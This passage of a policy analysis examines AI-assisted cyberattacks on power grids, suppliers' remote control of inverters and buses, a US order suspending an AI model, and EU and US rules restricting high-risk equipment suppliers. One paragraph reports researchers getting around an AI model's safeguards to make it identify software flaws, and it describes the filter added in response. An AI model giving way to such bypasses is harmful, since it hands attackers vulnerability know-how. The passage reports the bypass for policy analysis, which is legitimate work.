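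Other estimates are higher. In a scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, an attack cuts off power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States and causes losses between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal. If a long blackout is that costly, an attacker could cause $100 billion in damage with a smaller or shorter one than GovAI assumes. The cost per hour may also rise as a blackout continues, because telephone masts, water pumps and hospitals run out of backup power. But even if GovAI has overstated the required person-hours tenfold, the attack would have to be about 1,000 times as disruptive as the one in Ukraine.

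The Iberian blackout supports GovAI's view that causing a long outage takes more than triggering a blackout. Grid operators restored the transmission system within 16 hours, even though some attempts to restart it failed. An attacker who wanted the blackout to last a week would have to keep disrupting repairs or destroy equipment that crews could not quickly replace.

#### Whether AI removes the obstacle

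Coordination is the obstacle, which matters for GovAI's argument because software agents might eventually provide it. A hypothetical calculation shows how a moderate gain in reliability at each site could turn a nearly impossible attack into a likely one. Suppose an attack works only if it succeeds at 50 or more of 100 sites. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the whole attack has a chance of about 1 in 45,000. If each attempt has a 60% chance, the whole attack has a 98% chance.

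An attack on one site can make attacks on others harder or easier. Once the first break-in is detected, other operators have warning and can disconnect remote access. But if many sites share a password or a software flaw, an attacker can reuse the same method, as may have happened at the Polish farms. Tests of a model against one network at a time don't measure either effect.

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically for it. An AI system that let low-skilled attackers coordinate such an operation would probably create more serious dangers in other fields, so other thresholds should already have triggered a response. The most capable states may be able to carry it out without AI, but outside an active conflict they have good reason to fear retaliation, so GovAI considers it unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them.

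The second part of this argument depends on circumstances. Fear of retaliation restrains a state less if it expects to go unidentified, and investigators still disagree about who attacked Poland. This fear also restrains a state less in wartime. TechRadar links the increase in attacks on American infrastructure in 2026 to the US war with Iran, the kind of situation GovAI excludes.

GovAI suggests that a $10 billion attack may be a more useful threshold because it appears qualitatively easier. At the same cost per person, such an attack would leave 10 million people without power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. The shorter outage would last about as long as the Iberian blackout, so an attacker might not need to obstruct repairs.

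A still smaller attack may be the most attractive to a state. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the sabotage of a large American electricity company that cuts demand by 3 to 5 GW and leaves about a million customers without power. The modelled attacker wants to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. That is a clearer motive than an attacker would have for blacking out a third of the country in peacetime, though the model is a structured estimate rather than an observation.

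### What AI has done for defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. When AISI tried this on its own live systems, several models found and exploited critical flaws the institute had not known about, including faulty access controls and weaknesses in suppliers' software. The best models combined several flaws to reach data they were not authorised to access. AISI has since fixed the flaws.

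The experiment also showed that people still need to check the models' reports. Models that read the source code reported the most serious-looking problems, but also produced the most noise. In some cases AISI used a second model to filter the reports, and its engineers then checked the findings against the code and the live system. If a scan produces 200 reports and each takes half an hour to check, checking them all takes 100 hours. A large company can absorb that work, but it would occupy a small utility's only IT employee for two and a half weeks.

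AISI's systems are ordinary IT, and there are no comparable published results for AI that defends a working industrial network. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority, have described further uses for AI, such as mapping possible attack paths and investigating alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* summarises their suggestions. Security software stopped the wiper at the large Polish plant, but CERT Polska does not attribute this to AI.

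Slow updates to industrial equipment also limit the benefit of finding flaws faster. The American agencies advise operators to test every controller update before installing it, and many plants can install updates only during planned maintenance. If a plant shuts down once a year and flaws come to light at random times, a flaw stays open for six months on average, even if AI found it within a day. An attacker with a similar model can act during those months, so the operator has to rely on blocking access to the controller and watching for unexpected changes.

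US policy is meant to shorten the earlier stages of this process. S&P Global reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 created a central channel for infrastructure operators, the federal government and AI companies to work on fixing vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. The order also directs agencies to help local utilities obtain AI security tools. These tools will help most at utilities that also get staff to check the findings and make the repairs.

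## What a foreign supplier can still do to equipment it has sold

An attacker has to break into a device before commanding it, but the company that made the device often already has a working connection. A household owns the inverter it buys, but the manufacturer usually keeps much of the control over what it does, because the inverter accepts only software with the manufacturer's digital signature.

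### From the supplier's cloud to the device

In a typical home installation, the supplier's access works like this:

1. The installer registers the inverter on the supplier's cloud service. The owner and the installer each get an account, and the supplier decides what those accounts can do.
2. The inverter sends the cloud its output, temperature and fault records. Engineers use these diagnostics to find faults without a visit.
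3. The inverter or the cloud may check a licence, such as whether that model is approved for the country.
4. The supplier sends new firmware, the software built into the device. The inverter checks the signature, installs the firmware and restarts.

Every inverter manufacturer can access its inverters over the internet, for instance to update them, according to a source quoted in a Reuters analysis on Euronext's website. This access gives a supplier four powers, and the buyer has different defences against each.

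| Supplier's power | Example | Can the buyer detect it? | Can the buyer block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read output and fault records | Partly; data visibly leaves the site, but encryption hides the contents | Yes, by cutting or filtering the link |
| Change settings | Lower the voltage at which an inverter disconnects | Only by testing the device or comparing its settings with a saved copy | Mostly, by holding back updates and commands |
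| Stop the device | Make it refuse to run after a failed licence check | Yes, but only once it has stopped | Only in advance, and not if the trigger is already in the device |
| Withdraw support | End updates, spare parts or the cloud service | Yes | No; the buyer can only prepare for it |

Of the things a supplier can do remotely, changing settings may be the hardest to notice. An inverter with a lower disconnection voltage works normally until the grid's voltage rises, and then it disconnects too early, as some Spanish plants did in the Iberian blackout. Cutting the supplier's connection prevents remote changes, but the buyer also loses diagnostics and updates.

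### The undocumented radios

Utilities typically use firewalls to stop their inverters from communicating directly with the manufacturer. In a May 2025 article republished by TechCentral, Reuters reported that American experts who take grid equipment apart had found that some Chinese inverters contained communication devices not listed in the product documents. One of Reuters' two anonymous sources said that batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained such devices, including cellular radios. A radio with its own mobile connection could bypass the utility's firewall.

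The sources inferred that someone could use the devices to switch inverters off or change their settings. They did not describe anyone doing so, name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and the US government had not publicly acknowledged the discovery. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo". There could also be an innocent explanation. For example, a manufacturer might put the same circuit board in several models and omit from the manual a radio that only some customers use. The US energy department said such functions may not have been added with malicious intent, but that buyers need to know about them. It wants suppliers to provide software inventories, although these might not reveal an extra radio.

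The sources named no manufacturer, so none could answer a specific accusation. Huawei, which supplied 29% of the world's inverters in 2022, declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of smearing China's infrastructure achievements. A year later, when the European Commission decided to stop funding projects that use Chinese inverters, China's commerce ministry objected that the EU had called China a high-risk country without concrete evidence, according to Caixin's *Beijing Hits Back at EU Funding Block for Projects Using Chinese Inverters* (2026). Euronews reports that the Commission relied on classified and unclassified evidence from several member states.

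A manufacturer can already use the ordinary, documented connection to replace an inverter's firmware, which is a reason for concern apart from the radios. The ministry's objection about the radios is fair, since outsiders cannot check anonymous claims or classified files.

### The Deye inverters that stopped working

There is better evidence that a manufacturer's software can stop equipment after its sale. In November 2024, owners in the United States found that their inverters, made by the Chinese company Deye, had stopped and were displaying a message telling them to contact their dealer.

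Deye told the German technology site heise online that only "a few" inverters had shown the message and that it had not controlled them remotely. In heise online's *Photovoltaics*, the company describes a built-in mechanism that regularly checks whether an inverter is authorised and displays a warning if the check fails. Deye said its contracts forbid distributors from selling models in the United States that lack American safety certification. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competing supplier, noted that the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggests Deye also had a commercial motive. Sol-Ark, an American company whose inverters contain Deye hardware and software, said the affected units were unauthorised imports and that it had no control over Deye's actions.

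*Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on the IT blog BornCity, reports that inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, the check depended on a message from a server, and it matters little to the owner whether a person or a program sent it. The blog also lists more affected countries than Deye admits.

This shows that a supplier can build equipment that it can later stop for reasons of its own. It does not show that the Chinese government was involved or that the grid was in danger. If an approved model were removed from the list of authorised products by mistake, every connected inverter of that model might also stop at its next check.

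### What Ruter found in two buses

In 2025, Oslo's public transport authority, Ruter, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could access its bus remotely for diagnostics and software updates, and that a Romanian SIM card gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus, but did not report that anyone had done so. The cameras had no internet connection.

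The test compared a Chinese bus that could receive over-the-air updates with a Dutch VDL bus whose older technology could not. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* points out that Mercedes also offers a bus with remote updates. The result is therefore better evidence about remote updates than about Chinese engineering. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) adds that Yutong had not hidden the systems well, although one would expect it to have done so if it had wanted a secret way to disable the bus.

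Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", saying that the communication unit has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. The two accounts partly concern different systems, because a bus that loses battery power will stop even if nobody can control its brakes remotely. But they conflict over what the manufacturer can change, and Ruter's public summary does not include the technical data needed to settle this.

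A British investigation later agreed that someone could technically disable the buses remotely but found no evidence of sabotage, according to RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school. The British transport secretary has since told Parliament that garages install updates for the roughly 600 Yutong buses in England and none are sent remotely (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026)). That reduces the risk of tampering through remote updates, but a bus may still have a mobile connection for diagnostics.

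Ruter found the Yutong bus easy to protect because its critical systems had only one connection to the outside. Ruter is adding a firewall and a way to delay incoming updates so that it can examine them first. Experts involved in the test compared the bus to a car from 2016 and warned that later models with more automated driving would be harder to isolate.

### Why an inspection cannot settle the matter

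An inspection shows what a device contains on the day of the test, but even if the device is clean, a later update could change that. If a laboratory needs three months to examine an inverter's firmware and the manufacturer releases a new version every two months, each result will be out of date before the laboratory can publish it.

Refusing all updates doesn't solve the problem, because security fixes arrive through the same channel. Ruter's experts found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the provider corrected them. If a similar flaw were in the device itself, a buyer who blocked updates would not receive the fix.

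A bus operator can hold each update for two weeks and try it on a single bus first. This may reveal an update that stops the bus from starting, but every fix also arrives two weeks late. The operator must also confirm that the test bus received the same file as the others. A harmful function set to activate after the trial would still pass it.

An inspection also cannot reveal what a government will later order the supplier to do. The danger may come from an ordinary mistake, a function the supplier hid, or a government order that the supplier use its normal access.

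| Source of the danger | Who can use it | Can inspection find it? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the design or code | Anyone who discovers it | Often | A fix, usually from the supplier |
| A hidden function | The supplier and anyone who learns of it | Sometimes, though intent is hard to prove | Removing the part or replacing the software |
| A government's lawful order | The supplier, on the government's behalf | No, because the product may have no fault | Ending the supplier's access |

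Security flaws have mattered most so far. An interviewee in PV Tech's *SolarPower Europe* says that nearly every past cyberattack used products from "trusted" vendors or the credentials of legitimate users. This is a good reason to demand secure products from every country, but peacetime attacks are weaker evidence of what a government would order during a war.

#### Chinese and American legal powers

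Under the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017), Chinese citizens have a duty to cooperate with the intelligence and security agencies, as the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* explains. Experts told Reuters that companies have this duty too, which could give the Chinese government control over Chinese-made inverters abroad. Whether the duty includes disabling a customer's equipment is open to interpretation, but a foreign buyer would have little chance to contest this before a supplier complied.

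American law has given the government a similar power to observe. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let it direct communication providers to help it target foreigners abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. A court had to approve the programme's procedures. Congress let the provision lapse on 12 June 2026, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that collection would continue because the court authorises it for a year at a time.

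The US government can also use export controls to make a supplier withdraw a product from foreign customers. It applied them to two AI models on the day Section 702 lapsed.

### AI models and clouds run from abroad

When a customer uses an AI model over the internet, the supplier keeps the model and can read requests, change the model's behaviour or end the service without touching the customer's equipment.

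The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, and a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, for selected partners. On 12 June it received a US government letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

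The reason was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it had an interest in playing down the problem. The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again from 26 June, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, almost 19 days after the order, but customers who used it through other companies' clouds waited longer.

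After its return, Fable 5 behaved somewhat differently from the version customers had tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new filter blocks the reported technique but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. When the filter blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A utility that used Fable to check its control software could then get an answer from a model it had never evaluated. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also complained of worse answers in biology, though such complaints don't measure how much the model changed.

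Customers can look for such changes by asking the same test questions every day, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose a utility asks an assistant 200 questions and raises an alarm at six or more errors. If the assistant's error rate rose from 1% to 3%, the test would detect the change only a little more than half the time. A rise to 10% would almost certainly trigger the alarm.

Anthropic also required that customers' data be kept for 30 days with Fable so that it could investigate misuse. A grid company would therefore have to consider what its requests reveal about its network.

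There is no public evidence that the suspension disturbed a power grid, and Anthropic's other models remained available, but the suspension set a precedent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Countries that depend on American models now have a stronger reason to develop their own or find other suppliers.

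#### An Indian refinery loses its email

Cloud customers can also lose service because of a dispute between other countries. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-largest oil refinery and is mostly Russian-owned. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended its services to Nayara in India. Employees lost access to their official email and company data, and Nayara turned to an Indian email provider. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara protested that it had "fully paid-up licences".

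Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The refinery reduced its output in this period, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the reduction to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The case shows that a supplier can cut off an energy company's office systems, but it does not show that doing so stops the company's physical equipment.

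### Buying a whole system from one supplier

Some countries buy a complete power grid, mobile network or city control system from one company, which may also arrange the loan and train the staff. Such a turnkey contract can help a country with few specialist engineers, because the parts should work together and the supplier cannot blame another company if they don't.

A supplier that provides every part of a system can observe, change or stop any of it, and can withdraw support for all of it. If a city buys its traffic signals, cameras and mobile network from one supplier, a dispute over the maintenance contract could affect all three. Independent checks are also harder, because the supplier's own software reports whether the equipment is working. If the parts communicate using a protocol that only the supplier's products support, the city cannot replace them one at a time.

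In the Philippines, a consortium 40% owned by China's State Grid took over running the transmission system in 2009. A stake in the operator can bring influence over staff and purchases, but it does not by itself prove that a foreign company can switch the grid off.

Buying from several suppliers limits how much any one of them can stop. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance per year of cutting off its equipment. With a single supplier, the country has a 2% chance each year of losing everything. With four equal and independent suppliers, it has about an 8% chance of losing at least a quarter, but almost no chance of losing everything. A partial loss is more likely, but a country can keep enough reserve to cover a quarter of its system and could hardly do so for all of it. This works only if the suppliers are independent, because four companies that must obey the same government could all receive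 the same order.

A small importing country can also set conditions on access. An RSIS commentary reports that Singapore's twenty Yutong buses have no over-the-air capability, and that authorised staff must update the country's public buses on site through a cable. According to the commentary, a ban on such vehicles is less practical for Singapore because its economy depends on trade. Updating by cable is manageable for buses or substations, but updating 400,000 home chargers once, at half an hour each, would take 100 people about a year.

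## How governments restrict or supervise equipment they did not build

A government that worries about a foreign supplier's access to equipment can ban the supplier, refuse to fund its products, cut its remote connection, set security standards for what it sells, or make the buyer manage the risk. Most of these measures apply only to new purchases, so equipment already installed stays in use, often for ten years or more.

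| Instrument | Example | What it reaches | What it leaves in place | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding suppliers | US rule on connected cars | Chinese and Russian software and communication hardware in new cars | Cars already sold | US Commerce Department |
| Conditions on public money | EU guidance on inverters | New projects with EU funding | Installed inverters; projects without EU funding | European Commission, European Investment Bank (EIB) and other lenders |
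| Local control of remote access | Lithuania's electricity law | The supplier's connection to plants above 100 kW, old and new | The equipment itself; smaller plants | Lithuanian authorities |
| Product certification | EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products sold from December 2027 | Most products sold earlier | National market surveillance authorities |
| Duties on operators | EU directive NIS2 | Security management at medium and large companies | Any equipment whose risk the operator can justify | National cyber security authorities |

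### The EU's condition on inverter funding

In April 2026 the European Commission adopted interim guidance that withholds EU money from solar, wind and battery projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers. A supplier is high-risk if a government judges it open to pressure from a hostile state, whatever the technical quality of its product. According to Világgazdaság's *Ezt jó, ha tudják a napelemesek* (2026), companies with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea can count as high-risk. Developers who don't use EU money may still import and install Chinese inverters.

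The law firm CMS explains in *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters* that the condition also applies to indirect funding, so a commercial bank that lends with an EU guarantee may have to refuse a project that uses high-risk inverters. The Commission also encourages member states to apply the same condition to their own programmes.

The guidance sets different dates for different projects:

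- By 1 May 2026, developers had to notify the Commission of projects that had contracted high-risk inverters or might do so.
- By 1 November 2026, those projects had to be ready for Commission approval to keep their funding under the old terms. They still have to take cyber security measures.
- On 15 April 2027, the condition starts to apply to EU-funded projects outside the EU that have no connection to its grid, with limited exceptions.

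The Commission had not published the full guidance when CMS wrote its analysis, and other accounts differ. Világgazdaság, a Hungarian business newspaper, gives 1 September as the date for notification. Its article *Távolról is belenyúlhatnak a napelemek működésébe* (2026) reported that existing installations would also have to switch suppliers gradually after the November deadline. CMS finds no automatic duty to replace inverters in projects that have already signed their financing, although a later refinancing could bring them under the condition. CMS's reading fits a funding rule better, because a lender has little influence over a project once it has paid out the money.

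#### The refusal to delay

Investors and the renewable energy industry asked for more time, and the Commission held a round table with them in June. In September it decided to keep the November date, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). CursDeGuvernare.ro's *Comisia Europeană respinge apelurile de a amâna eliminarea treptată a invertoarelor* adds that the EIB, which has to apply the condition, was among the institutions that doubted whether other manufacturers could supply enough inverters at an acceptable price. Within the Commission, the Secretariat-General had wanted a strict approach, while the department for international partnerships had opposed one.

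The Commission answered that other suppliers already offered enough inverters and that the extra cost was modest. According to Világgazdaság, it has promised exemptions for projects that would otherwise be delayed by more than a year, or that have compelling political or security reasons for one. The rule's effect will depend largely on how generously the Commission grants these exemptions.

### What the inverter condition costs and changes

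S&P Global analyst Cormac Gilligan expects inverters from European manufacturers to cost 10 to 20% more, according to the company's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). He considers this a small burden because inverters are a small part of a project's cost. If a hypothetical €50 million solar farm included €2.5 million for inverters, the increase would be €250,000 to €500,000, at most 1% of the total. New warranties, maintenance contracts and designs would add to that.

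The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects delays and shortages to matter as well. It surveyed or interviewed more than 30 suppliers, developers, distributors and solar associations, many of which would gain from a looser rule. Energy Global reports Wood Mackenzie's estimate for Central and Eastern Europe, pv magazine's *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026) gives its estimate for the whole EU, and pv magazine Deutschland's *Wood Mackenzie* (2026) gives its figure for batteries.

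| Question | S&P Global | Wood Mackenzie |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the condition affect? | About 20% of projects | Over 21 GW of solar inverters and 13 GW of battery inverters, 2027–2030 |
| How much can other suppliers provide? | Over 50 GW from European factories and potentially 100 GW from elsewhere | Over 150 GW by the end of 2027 |
| How many fewer solar and battery installations? | No estimate | 3% in the EU; at least 5% in Central and Eastern Europe, 2027–2030 |

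The two firms agree that the world has enough factories, but a factory in Spain does not help a Czech developer this year if its owner has no sales office, spare parts or technicians in the Czech Republic. Jan Krčmář, the head of the Czech Solar Association, told S&P Global that this local support varies by country. He accepts the reasons for the measure but would have preferred a phased introduction. Central and Eastern Europe also relies more on EU loans, and Chinese manufacturers have built strong service networks there.

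Estimates of how much the condition affects differ more. S&P Global puts European demand at about 60 GW of inverters a year, so Wood Mackenzie's 21 GW over four years would be about 9% of demand. *Ban on high-risk PV inverters to impact 14% of EU solar demand* (2026) reports a figure between the two firms' estimates. The estimates probably differ partly because S&P Global counts projects while Wood Mackenzie counts capacity.

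On any of these figures, most new inverters will still come from China. Chinese companies now supply a little over 80% of Europe's solar inverters. If the condition excludes them from between 9% and 20% of the market, and the affected projects would otherwise have bought Chinese inverters as often as the rest, the Chinese share falls to between 64% and 73%. Europe would still add around 40 GW of Chinese inverters a year to a grid designed to withstand the sudden loss of 3 GW. Its dependence would therefore keep growing, but more slowly. The condition can still help other manufacturers grow, which a later and stricter law would need.

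### From countries to individual suppliers

The Commission proposed such a law in January 2026, as a revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act, together with changes to NIS2. According to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), the Commission could first designate a country as a cyber security concern and then classify suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. Those suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, public contracts and the bodies that write technical standards. The Commission could also order companies in critical sectors to remove equipment they had bought legally, which the inverter guidance does not require.

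Member states objected to several parts of this. In a progress report of 22 May 2026, the Council, where their governments negotiate EU laws, asked for a clearer method of identifying high-risk suppliers. Some governments doubted whether the EU had the power to decide such matters. Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, had strengthened that doubt in *Elisa Eesti*, a case about Huawei equipment in Estonia. Her opinion leaves each state to determine what its national security requires. Tar (2026) reported in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* that by July many governments wanted more control over decisions on suppliers and countries.

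The proposal's focus has since shifted from countries to individual companies. In September, a draft report for the European Parliament's industry committee proposed targeting individual suppliers, according to *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). In late November, the governments dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, which cites Politico. The EU could still ban or remove a particular company's equipment. Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final text, and neither change alters the April guidance on inverter funding.

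Listing suppliers takes more work than listing countries. If a country has 40 inverter manufacturers, one decision about the country covers all of them and any founded there later, whereas a list of suppliers needs 40 assessments, each of which a company can challenge in court. A list of brands can also miss equipment sold under another name, such as the Sol-Ark inverters with Deye hardware and software. For this reason, CMS advises developers to check the brand and also who owns the supplier, hosts its data and sends its firmware updates.

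Restricting individual suppliers rather than whole countries gives a company a reason to change. A manufacturer that hands its cloud service and signing keys to an independent European operator could ask for a new assessment. Under a country designation, it might remain excluded whatever it did.

### Mobile networks and cars

The EU's experience with 5G suggests that many governments will be slow to restrict suppliers if each decides for itself. In January 2020 the member states agreed on a non-binding "toolbox" of measures, which include assessing suppliers and keeping high-risk ones out of the most sensitive parts of a network. In a June 2023 review, the Commission found that 24 of the 27 states had passed or were preparing laws that let them restrict suppliers, but only ten had imposed restrictions.

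The restrictions also differ in strictness. A 2021 Romanian law allows mobile operators to use only equipment from government-authorised manufacturers. The government refused to authorise Huawei in 2024, and Huawei sued, arguing that the refusal was not based on any objective assessment or concrete finding about the company. A Bucharest court has suspended the case until the Court of Justice rules in *Elisa Eesti* (Moise, 2026, *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat*). Germany instead reached an agreement with its operators in 2024. They must remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core network by the end of 2026 and replace the software that manages the radio network by the end of 2029, but they can keep Chinese antennas.

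Governments may have to pay for the removal of equipment. In June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay the network operator TDC NET about $12 million for removing Huawei equipment, because the removal had gone beyond what regulation required (Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). Governments that order the removal of installed inverters could face similar claims from many more owners.

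The United States gave carmakers long notice of its ban on certain Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 prohibits Chinese and Russian software for automated driving and for connecting a car to outside networks, starting with model year 2027. The ban extends to hardware for connecting to those networks in model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control also cannot sell connected cars in the United States starting with model year 2027, even if they build them there. Carmakers and importers declare to the department that they comply.

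The rule exempts software written before 17 March 2026, provided that no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains it afterwards. Carmakers therefore do not have to rewrite old code at once, but someone other than the people who wrote it must fix its flaws. The rule applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not cover a city bus like the Yutong that Ruter tested.

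### Cutting the connection and keeping the equipment

In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament banned remote access to the control systems of solar, wind and battery plants above 100 kW by manufacturers from countries that the national security strategy treats as threats, including China. The ban has applied to new plants since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026. Owners can keep their inverters but must arrange monitoring and updates without giving the manufacturer control.

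Of the five instruments in the first table, this one does the most to address equipment already in use, and it costs much less than replacing it. But it does not stop a harmful function already in the device.

Since 28 July 2026, the United States has restricted every new inverter model produced abroad unless the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Defense gives conditional approval, according to S&P Global. The restriction depends on where the factory is, so it applies to inverters made in Germany as well as those made in China. Because it covers new models, it appears to leave older ones on the market, and those may be less secure.

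### General duties on products and operators

Other laws apply whatever the supplier's nationality. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers most products that connect to a network, including inverters and chargers. From 11 December 2027 manufacturers must design them securely and provide security updates for as long as customers can expect to use them, normally at least five years. Since September 2026 they have also had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Manufacturers assess most products themselves, and inverters are not on the lists of products that need stricter assessment. The act excludes cars, which fall under the UN regulations on vehicle security and software updates.

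NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) requires companies that run essential services to manage their cyber risks, including those from direct suppliers, and to send a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive does not specify which inverter a grid company must buy, so a company that uses a Chinese supplier may comply if it has assessed the supplier and limited the supplier's access.

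In North America, NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards are mandatory for the large power plants and transmission companies they cover. One standard requires a plan for the security risks of buying control equipment and software, and another requires a way to detect and cut off a supplier's remote session. Neither standard bans specific suppliers. NERC and its regional bodies check compliance and can impose fines.

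The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. The developer must test it, document it and make human oversight possible. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying these duties (German Marshall Fund, *TransatlanTech Insider*, 2025). According to The National Law Review, the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly.

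The definition of a safety component is also narrow. It covers only what protects people or equipment, such as software that monitors for dangerous water pressure. A solar forecast or charging schedule is part of normal operation, so it probably falls outside the definition, even though an error in either could overload a line.

### Devices too small for the rules

A fleet of 400,000 home chargers can change demand by 2.8 GW, but most of these rules measure each device, site or company separately.

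| Rule | What brings something under it | Why the fleet can escape |
|---|---|---|
| EU inverter guidance | EU money for an energy project | Households buy chargers themselves, and the guidance covers inverters |
| Lithuania's access limit | A solar, wind or battery plant above 100 kW | Each charger draws 7 kW and is not a power plant |
| NERC standards | Generally a plant of about 20 MW or more | No single site is large enough |
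| NIS2 | Usually at least 50 staff or finances above €10 million | A small aggregator can control a large fleet |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Any connected product sold from December 2027 | It covers the charger but not how many one company controls |
| AI Act | An AI safety component | Scheduling is probably not a safety function |

NIS2 covers aggregators and operators of charging points, but normally not small ones. An aggregator with 40 employees that earned €20 a year from each of its 400,000 customers would have a turnover of €8 million and would count as small. A member state can still designate such a company if a failure would have serious effects, but someone has to identify it first.

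Rooftop solar has the same problem. At 10 kW per home, 300,000 homes have a combined capacity of 3 GW, the amount the European grid can lose at once, yet each home is far below Lithuania's threshold. Lowering the threshold to zero would cover every home with solar panels, but households lack the knowledge and staff to take over updates from the manufacturer.

It would be more practical to regulate whoever can command the devices, according to how many megawatts they can switch. A 2024 EU network code for cross-border electricity is a step in this direction, since it classifies companies by how much an attack on them would affect the grid. Britain's planned licence for load controllers would also apply to the company that switches the devices. To close the gap, such rules would also have to cover a foreign manufacturer that can reach the same devices through its own cloud.

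### Judging by country or by technical test

China's government and businesses argue that regulators should judge a product by its technical quality. Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) reports that the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade considers the EU's proposals inconsistent with World Trade Organization rules and wants country-specific provisions removed. China Daily's *Regulatory overreach masks EU's malaise* (2026), an editorial in a state newspaper, calls the draft's "non-technical risks" vague. These sources have an obvious interest in opposing the rules, but EU governments also asked for a clearer method.

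Testing equipment has advantages over judging it by country of origin. Tests apply to every supplier, so they also find exploitable flaws in American and European products, and a supplier that fails can learn what to fix. Country of origin doesn't reveal these flaws, and a buyer who relies on it might wrongly treat an untested inverter from a friendly country as safe.

But a test cannot rule out a later update or government order. The best argument for considering a supplier's home country is that its law and politics are evidence of what the state could compel its companies to do in a conflict. This argument also applies to allies, since a US order suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 for customers worldwide.

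The risk of retaliation affected the EU's decision more than this argument did. *ΕΕ* (2026), in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that China had called the designation of countries "blatant protectionism" and threatened countermeasures, and that the Netherlands asked the other governments to consider the consequences. Under the new plan, the EU would assess each sector across the bloc for risks from foreign governments without publicly naming a country as a threat. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that the EU could lose geopolitical influence if it would not even name the countries it considered dangerous.

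Retaliation could also affect security directly. Europe's installed Chinese inverters will need spare parts and security updates for years, and their manufacturers could withhold both. A government that plans to exclude a supplier should therefore first make sure owners can run the existing equipment without the supplier's help.

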